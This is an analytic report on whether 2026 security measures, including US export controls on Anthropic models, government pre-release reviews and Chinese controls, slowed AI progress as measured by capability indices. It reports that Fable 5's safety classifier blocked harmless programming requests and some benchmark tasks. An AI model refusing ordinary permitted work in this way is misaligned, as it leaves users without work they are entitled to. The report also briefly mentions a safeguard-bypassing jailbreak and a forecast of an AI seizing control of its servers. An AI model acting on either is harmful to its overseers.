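Lutnick's second ground also fits the order poorly. The regulation on military intelligence applies to a list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown calls that scope unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court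 may never rule on the order.

### How access returned

Lutnick eased the order on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Mythos 5 could return to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had more safeguards. That makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who the users were, since it had approved the users of Mythos 5 by name, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

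He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and customers could use Fable 5 again on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests during ordinary programming more often, and this friction continued after the ban ended. The blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead.

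Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests and research. It did not say how much computing power it would provide. By the delay formula, giving up 1% of its research computing would mean a delay of just over two days, assuming its computing supply grows fivefold a year.

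### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

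OpenAI started the limited preview on June 26. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, the company sent officials the names of possible customers and received the officials' feedback. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI cooperated reluctantly, saying in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend against cyberattacks.

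On July 7 OpenAI announced that general release would follow on July 9. Axios reported that the government had approved the release after more tests and meetings, and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. A White House official disputed the claim of approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

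No law required OpenAI to wait, so the official may have been formally right. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Bloomberg's Ghaffary and Eastland, reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration. Axios' source said OpenAI was already discussing the release with officials before the order to Anthropic, so the order probably added to existing pressure.

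General release came 13 days after the preview began. The government's request may have caused less than 13 days of delay, because OpenAI also planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the wider launch. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the model generally on June 26 and done that testing afterward if the government had not intervened.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

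Government testing of unreleased models began as a voluntary arrangement, which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect when and how models reached the public.

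President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), extended this approach. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and can choose the partners together with officials. A draft in May had allowed 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

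The 30-day review comes before release to partners, so a company that then ran a 13-day preview like OpenAI's would reach general release 43 days after the government got the model. Most of that time need not be extra delay. If the company needed 20 of the review days to finish its own tests anyway, the review would add only ten days.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The White House official relied on this clause when denying that OpenAI needed permission. But the clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used export law to impose a license requirement on Anthropic.

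At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), a congressman doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. A company may therefore decline the review without breaking any rule, but it risks a binding letter. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* also predicts that participation will be close to mandatory in practice.

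The administration finalized the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published and that open-source developers had largely missed the chance to see it in advance. A small developer that has never seen the framework can't prepare for a review, so it loses more time than a large one that can start early.

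September's White House accord is also voluntary. BIS issued a binding rule in November, but it concerns computing hardware. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world that rent more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule could slow the training of Chinese models, but it does not restrict who may use American models.

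The November rule also removed a published Biden-era export control on model weights that the government had never enforced. Five months earlier, BIS had controlled two models by private letter. The rule also applied export law to remote access again, this time to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules.

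### China's controls on people, deals and releases

Beijing has not published a rule limiting travel by AI staff, so the evidence for such limits comes from news reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid non-urgent trips to the United States. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards whom they had met. Officials feared that travelers would reveal secrets, or that the United States would detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent was holding their passports.

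These reports rely on unnamed sources and are nearly two years old. The limits they describe differ from the order to Anthropic, which took a model away from foreign staff. A Chinese researcher who can't attend an American conference still has every tool at work but loses informal contact with foreign colleagues. That might slow research, as broken scientific contacts did after 1914, though researchers can now read most foreign papers online. The limits could also help Chinese developers by making it harder for foreign companies to recruit their staff.

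In 2020 the Chinese government added several AI technologies, including systems that recommend personalized content, to a list of those that companies may export only with a license. At the time, the United States was pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. The new rule gave the Chinese government a say in whether a sale could include TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

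In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. China's Ministry of Commerce announced in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that two of the founders could not leave China during the review. In April, China's state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

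Blocking the purchase of a startup does not directly delay a model. It may slow later research if the startup can't raise as much money elsewhere, and it may discourage other founders or persuade them to leave China earlier. A list of model releases would not show either effect.

China's clearest control on release is its rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence opinion. The government's main concern is political content. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on March 16, 2023, and opened it to everyone on August 31, after official approval. The 168-day gap was far longer than in either American case, but Baidu was also still improving the product, and the rules did not exist for most of that time.

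The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use that does not reach the public in China. They don't forbid companies from publishing a model's weights, and Chinese open models were still reaching foreign users in 2026. Anthropic tested one, Kimi K2.7, when it compared other models with Fable 5. Officials could discourage particular releases in private, and outsiders would have trouble telling that apart from a commercial decision.

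### Which of the four things were late

The table shows what each measure delayed: training, internal deployment, general release or access for users in other countries.

| Measure | Status | What it delayed | Known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to Anthropic | Official and binding | General release and foreign access; internal deployment for foreign staff | About 18 days for customers; 14 for foreign staff |
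| Request to OpenAI | Voluntary, but under pressure | General release and foreign access | At most 13 days from the start of the preview |
| US testing agreements and executive order | Official and voluntary | General release, if the review outlasts the company's own tests | Up to 30 days before partners get access |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Official and binding | Training by Chinese companies that rent chips abroad | Not yet known |
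| Chinese travel limits | Reported | Possibly research, through lost contacts | Not known |
| Chinese control of deals and technology exports | Official and binding | Nothing directly; possibly later research | Not known |
| Chinese registration of public AI services | Official and binding | General release in China | 168 days for Ernie Bot, with other causes |

Only the order to Anthropic clearly interfered with an American developer's own work, by barring some of its staff from the newest models. Anthropic has not said how many employees this affected or what work they could not do. It restored their access to Mythos 5 after the letter of June 26, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

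We can roughly estimate the loss by assuming that 40% of Anthropic's researchers were on temporary visas and that the new models made researchers 20% faster than Opus 4.8 did. If the researchers on visas went back to Opus 4.8 for 14 days, the research staff as a whole would have lost slightly less than one day of progress. If those on visas could do no useful work without the new models, the loss would have been 5.6 days. The actual loss was probably closer to the lower figure, since most of these researchers could have continued other projects.

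A permanent ban would be far more serious. By the earlier calculation, losing 40% of researchers would extend a 24-month project to 40 months. This is an upper limit, because the company would have strong reasons to move people to other tasks, hire Americans or help staff become permanent residents. Still, restricting foreign employees could delay development far more than restricting customers.

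A short ban may also affect people who are deciding where to work. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He said this within hours of the order, before anyone could have measured departures. His prediction is plausible for researchers who expect further bans, but the quick exemption for Anthropic's own staff probably reassured some of them.

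Anthropic's later releases show no obvious setback. The company launched Opus 5 in late July, less than four weeks after the controls ended. But that model must have been well advanced by June, so we can infer little from its release date about research that the ban may have interrupted.

### The security case and the critics

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from its users. If a foreign intelligence service had bypassed them, it could have collected unknown flaws within days and would still have had them after the model was withdrawn. Officials who suspect such a breach therefore have a reason to act before they are sure. The administration also claimed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when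 Amazon raised its concerns.

This is a good argument for giving the government the power to act quickly, but the public evidence supports it less in the case of Fable 5. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code in the Amazon report. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that ability from anyone. Anthropic had an interest in this result. Kessler told Congress that the government assessed the risk itself, but the public has not seen that assessment, so outsiders can't compare the two.

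The order also harmed security. The organizations that were using Mythos 5 to repair important software lost access to it for two weeks. According to Axios, the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

Many critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the government's aim. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked what standard Lutnick had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

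Such a regime also makes it easier to punish a company that has angered the government. The order to Anthropic came three months after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models. There is no proof that the dispute influenced Lutnick, and the similar request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about this class of model regardless of who made it. However, OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a binding order after launch.

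Unclear rules can cause delay even without an order. A developer that doesn't know what would trigger a letter has a reason to wait until officials seem satisfied, and the wait will look like its own decision. Kessler rejected calls for more rulemaking, saying that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. Officials can respond to a new jailbreak with a private letter the same evening, while writing a public rule may take months. The government could publish general criteria for sending such letters and still act as quickly.

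Customers complained that they lost a product with almost no warning. If a new model brings in $500 million a month, as assumed earlier, 18 days offline would cost about $300 million, although Anthropic probably lost less because customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Investors may also worry about further orders. Kahn thought the ban could make them less enthusiastic about Anthropic's stock market listing, which still went ahead in the autumn.

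The loss of trust may last longest abroad. A Canadian law firm or a British bank now knows that Washington can cut off its access to an American model in an evening. Such customers may keep a second supplier ready, or download an open model, possibly a Chinese one, that no government can switch off remotely. If many did so, American developers would have less money for chips, and the June order, which at first delayed only access, could eventually slow their research too.

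## What progress data and forecasts show

If security measures seriously slowed AI development in 2026, models should have improved more slowly than before. Checking this requires a scale that can compare models from different years. A single test can't provide this, because models soon get nearly every question right.

### The frontier in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI uses at least four results for each model, from more than three dozen tests. Many models have taken the same tests, so Epoch AI can estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability together. The units are arbitrary. As Globaia explains, the scale gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, and every other score has meaning only by comparison.

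Epoch AI found that the frontier, the best score any model has reached so far, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. An estimate that starts in April 2024 gives a recent rate of about 15 points a year. The table compares the record-setting models of 2026 with the 14-point trend, which Epoch AI fitted before it had a score for Astra.

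| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5 | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 167 | 165.3 | +1.7 |

On September 1, twelve weeks after the release of Fable 5, Epoch AI's data contained no better model, and the frontier was 2.7 points below the trend. OpenAI's training pauses and the US government's order to Anthropic both fell in those twelve weeks, but the gap does not by itself show that they slowed progress. The frontier had also gone 14 weeks without advancing in late 2024 and 15 weeks in early 2025, long before companies began pausing training over security. Astra later put the frontier back above the trend.

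The yearly rate therefore depends heavily on the end date. The frontier rose at 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Fable 5 in June. The rate falls to 10 if we count up to September 1, but is 16 if we include Astra's release two days later.

Results from the newest models don't suggest a standstill either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 69.9% on a programming test, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. Anthropic also called Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity, where it had suspended some evaluations over the summer. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.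 The companies reported most of these results themselves, and the tests are too new to show a long-term trend.

### What size of delay the index could detect

Epoch AI's figures imply that record-setting models typically score about 1.2 points above or below the trend line, or roughly a month of progress. The table shows how far below the line the frontier would fall under several slowdowns, assuming a normal rise of 15 points a year.

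| Slowdown | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause | 0.6 |
| 22-day delay, as from monitoring half of all research computing | 0.9 |
| Six-week delay | 1.7 |
| Work 10% slower for one year | 1.5 |
| Work 10% slower for two years | 3.0 |
| Work 30% slower for one year | 4.5 |

Epoch AI's trend reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, and Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that a new record-setting model at that date will score between 164.5 and 174. To fall below that range, a model would have to score about 3.5 points under the trend, which is equivalent to three months' progress. Only the last slowdown in the table is that large.

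Several record-setting models together make a better test than one. If we knew the trend line exactly, two might be enough to reveal a six-week delay, while detecting a two-week pause would take about 16, or more than two years of waiting at the recent rate. But the trend line is uncertain. A rough calculation from the 13 models it is based on suggests that the yearly rate could be about 1.4 points higher or lower. A lasting 10% slowdown would lower the rate by the same amount, so it could easily go undetected even in a trend measured over 21 months.

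The scores also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. GPT-5.5 Pro started at 159, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. ProPakistani reported a score of 160 in June, and by September it was 161.7. Fable 5 rose from 161 to 162.5 over the summer, while Gemini 3 Pro has lost about a point since an earlier edition. The revision to GPT-5.5 Pro's score alone was larger than the effect of a six-week delay. Comparing models within one edition avoids some of this problem, but a revision that raises the newest models' scores more than those of older models still makes progress look faster.

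### Unreleased models and blocked answers

The index mostly covers models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's September list has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used ECI scores from Anthropic's own tests to estimate that the model was more than eight months of progress ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anyone who followed only public models in April would have missed most of that gain and might have mistaken a delayed release for slower research.

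In November METR showed how much data from unreleased models can matter, using Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes scores for such models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to its data from newer, unreleased models. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos on an otherwise steady trend, but that the internal models' scores rule this out.

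Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, even though Anthropic paused its riskier training environments that summer. The pause may still have delayed those models or made them weaker.

Safeguards can also lower a released model's test scores. The Decoder reports that Fable 5's filters sent about 8% of the tasks in one widely used set of tests, mostly science questions, to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers accepted the substitute answers, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures. The organization behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its secret questions. If enough of Epoch AI's tests included blocked questions, Epoch could mistake a restriction meant to stop misuse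 for a loss of capability.

### A faster year can hide a cost

Security measures may have slowed Anthropic's research even though its progress sped up overall. METR estimates that the company progressed 1.9 times as fast as before. If the measures made research 10% slower, the figure without them would have been 2.1, and if they made it 25% slower, it would have been 2.5. METR's estimate is consistent with either case because it compares Anthropic with its own past, and there is no data on how fast the company would have progressed in the same year without the measures.

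To estimate how much speed was lost to security, we would have to know what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty. In the spring, Todd had concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. These judgments concern different months, and AI's contribution may have grown in between. But if estimates of the largest influence are this uncertain, nobody can subtract it and treat the remainder as the effect of security.

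Earlier forecasts can't replace the missing record. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Progress in the year of the security pauses was much faster than that forecast implied, but this doesn't show that the pauses helped.

According to Infobae, METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Anthropic's redactions also make these judgments hard to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV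 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Task horizons

METR also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rates each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The scale runs from a few seconds to many hours.

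The time-horizon measure is even less suited to detecting small delays. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit above 20 hours that METR attributed to a lack of test data. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a six-week delay would shorten the model's horizon by 23%, to about 3 hours 42 minutes, a difference too small to detect with such a wide range. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% cut the same model's horizon to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so whether there appears to have been progress can depend on the success rate chosen.

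When the longest horizon was 12 hours, Fox wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this was close to the most METR's tasks could measure. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and METR has to pay experts to do them before it knows how long they take. If progress among the strongest models appeared to slow, it would therefore be hard to tell whether it had really slowed or the test had become too easy.

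The measures also differ on much larger changes. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year. Epoch AI later analysed four measures and found an acceleration in some but not all. Since the measures differ on when progress nearly doubled in speed, they are unlikely to show whether security slowed it by a tenth.

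### How far Chinese models trail

Secrecy could slow followers even if its effect on the leaders is too small to see. As a rough test, we can use Epoch AI's scores to look up when an American model first scored as high as a given Chinese model. The last column of the table instead uses the date when the trend line reached that score, which smooths out the jumps between record-setting models.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI score | Months since an American model first matched it | Months behind the trend |
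|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The gap grew during 2025 and seems to have narrowed again by the summer of 2026, while American companies were tightening security. However, Kimi K3's true score could plausibly lie anywhere from 154.7 to 159.7. That would put it three to seven months behind the trend, so the gap may not have narrowed at all.

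Most of these models have public weights, and the results are broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Amodei's range of six to 12 months between American and Chinese models is somewhat higher. He may have included models that American companies had not yet released, which would make the gap wider than a comparison of released models shows. The gap also depends on when it is measured. In September Astra scored almost ten points more than Kimi K3 had in July, which is about eight months of progress at the trend rate.

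Withholding a model reduces the lead that outsiders can see. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. He meant the lead over competitors on the market, while Anthropic's staff were using the model throughout that period.

### Secrecy, copying and chips

A gap of about five months could mean that secrecy works and Chinese developers need that time to rediscover what American companies hide. It could equally be the time they need to train and release a model based on copied methods, which would mean that secrecy fails. A shortage of chips would produce a similar gap whether or not secrecy works.

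The first reasoning models are the clearest test of secrecy's effect, because OpenAI hid their reasoning traces from the start. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days later and scored four points higher on the ECI. Hiding the traces and the method therefore delayed DeepSeek in matching o1-preview by at most a little over four months. DeepSeek would have needed some of that time even with full instructions, so secrecy probably caused less delay than that. This is only one case, though, and DeepSeek could see from o1-preview that such a model was possible.

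Anthropic's policy staff put more weight on chips. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei had argued in early 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that DeepSeek's success made limits on chip exports more important. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but the argument is sound within its limits, because using a stolen method also takes chips.

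However, chips alone don't explain why the gap is so small. Anthropic itself says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, while Chinese developers are not far behind in model quality. Something else must be making up for the missing chips, whether distillation, theft, published research, good engineering or all of these together. MTS Live's *America First* describes the Chinese teams as extremely talented and raises the question of how anyone could measure each factor's share. It mentions a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, but says it is unclear how confident he would be in it.

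MTS Live argues that if followers depend on American work, slowing the American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too, so everyone would move more slowly and the gap would stay the same. This possible dependence also undermines the comparison that worked best in the historical studies, between people affected by a restriction and similar people who were not. From June 9 to September 1, the best American score in the index did not rise, while the best Chinese score rose by 3.8 points. This difference does not establish that security slowed the Americans, because Chinese developers may have been learning from American models released months earlier and so may not be an unaffected group. Astra also reversed the pattern two days later.

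A better test may come in 2027. If copying was the main reason Chinese models stayed close, the blocks on distillation and the restricted releases of 2026 should make Chinese models released from early 2027 onwards fall further behind. But the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies should have the same effect at about the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* recommends that the United States protect both its lead in chips and its secrets. That may be sensible policy, but doing both at once makes it harder to find out which one worked. Researchers could still separate the two effects a little, since stricter secrecy should affect every follower, while the chip rule should mostly affect companies that rented computing power abroad.

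### AI 2027 and its security forecast

Some forecasts include security from the start. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. A supplement to the scenario, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), divides RAND's security levels into one scale for model weights and another for algorithmic secrets. RAND published its own scale for insights more than a year later.

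The supplement covers the security levels of the two projects, the hacking ability of AI systems, and the chance that an AI gains full control of the servers it runs on. It doesn't cover research time lost to security. Converting a security level into a delay would require an estimate of how much slower people work at that level, which the RAND studies behind the scale don't provide.

In the AI 2027 scenario, weak security mainly reduces OpenBrain's lead over China. China steals the weights of an American model and then stays only two to three months behind through 2027. OpenBrain's security becomes quite good only by December 2027, after the company has built three major models. The strictest protection therefore comes too late to slow most of the research in the scenario.

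The scenario's treatment of sabotage comes closest to an assumption about delay. Each side may attack the other's project, and the forecasters assumed that neither would gain much on the other as a result. They were unsure about this. If attacking is much easier than defending, both projects could lose a lot of time, and sabotage would then cause far more delay than any security rule. The assumption rests on judgment, since nobody has observed two countries sabotaging each other's AI projects on that scale.

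By November 2026 the AI 2027 scenario looked too slow in one respect, because thezvi put METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of its timeline. But the gap of about five months between Kimi K3 and the American trend was wider than the gap of two to three months that follows the theft in the scenario. Both comparisons are loose, because the scenario describes a single leading company and its figure for the Chinese gap is for the following year. They also can't test how much security slows progress, because the scenario never specified this.

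### Forecasts and surveys of delay

thezvi relays a naive extrapolation from METR's report in which AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. If it took 12 months, a 10% slowdown from security would add 40 days, and a six-week halt would add at most 42. Such a forecast could easily be wrong by a year or more, so leaving security out would not make it noticeably worse. Security would change a timeline greatly only if it slowed work by something like the 30% that scientists lost after 1914, or if it stopped work for many months.

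Forecasters have studied a related cause of delay, slower growth in computing power, in more detail. A paper co-authored by a METR researcher, mentioned in a progress report by METR (2025), examined how much this would slow the growth of AI's ability to work independently. The same approach could estimate the delay from security measures that use up chips or the money to buy them, but not the delay from researchers waiting for permission to open files.

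Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The warning includes no estimate of the size of the slowdown, and companies list many possible misfortunes in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. It still confirms that Anthropic considers the effect possible.

Surveys of staff could fill part of the gap, but the answers might be unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's speed is not the same as a gain in the company's. A poll of the same employees about time lost to security would have the same faults, and annoyance at slow logins might push the answers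 up. Employees can remember being locked out of a cluster, but they can't report the ideas they would have had if they had seen another team's results.

A more useful survey would collect counts, such as the hours respondents waited for access last week or the number of experiments that started late. Forecasters could then check the answers against the company's access logs.
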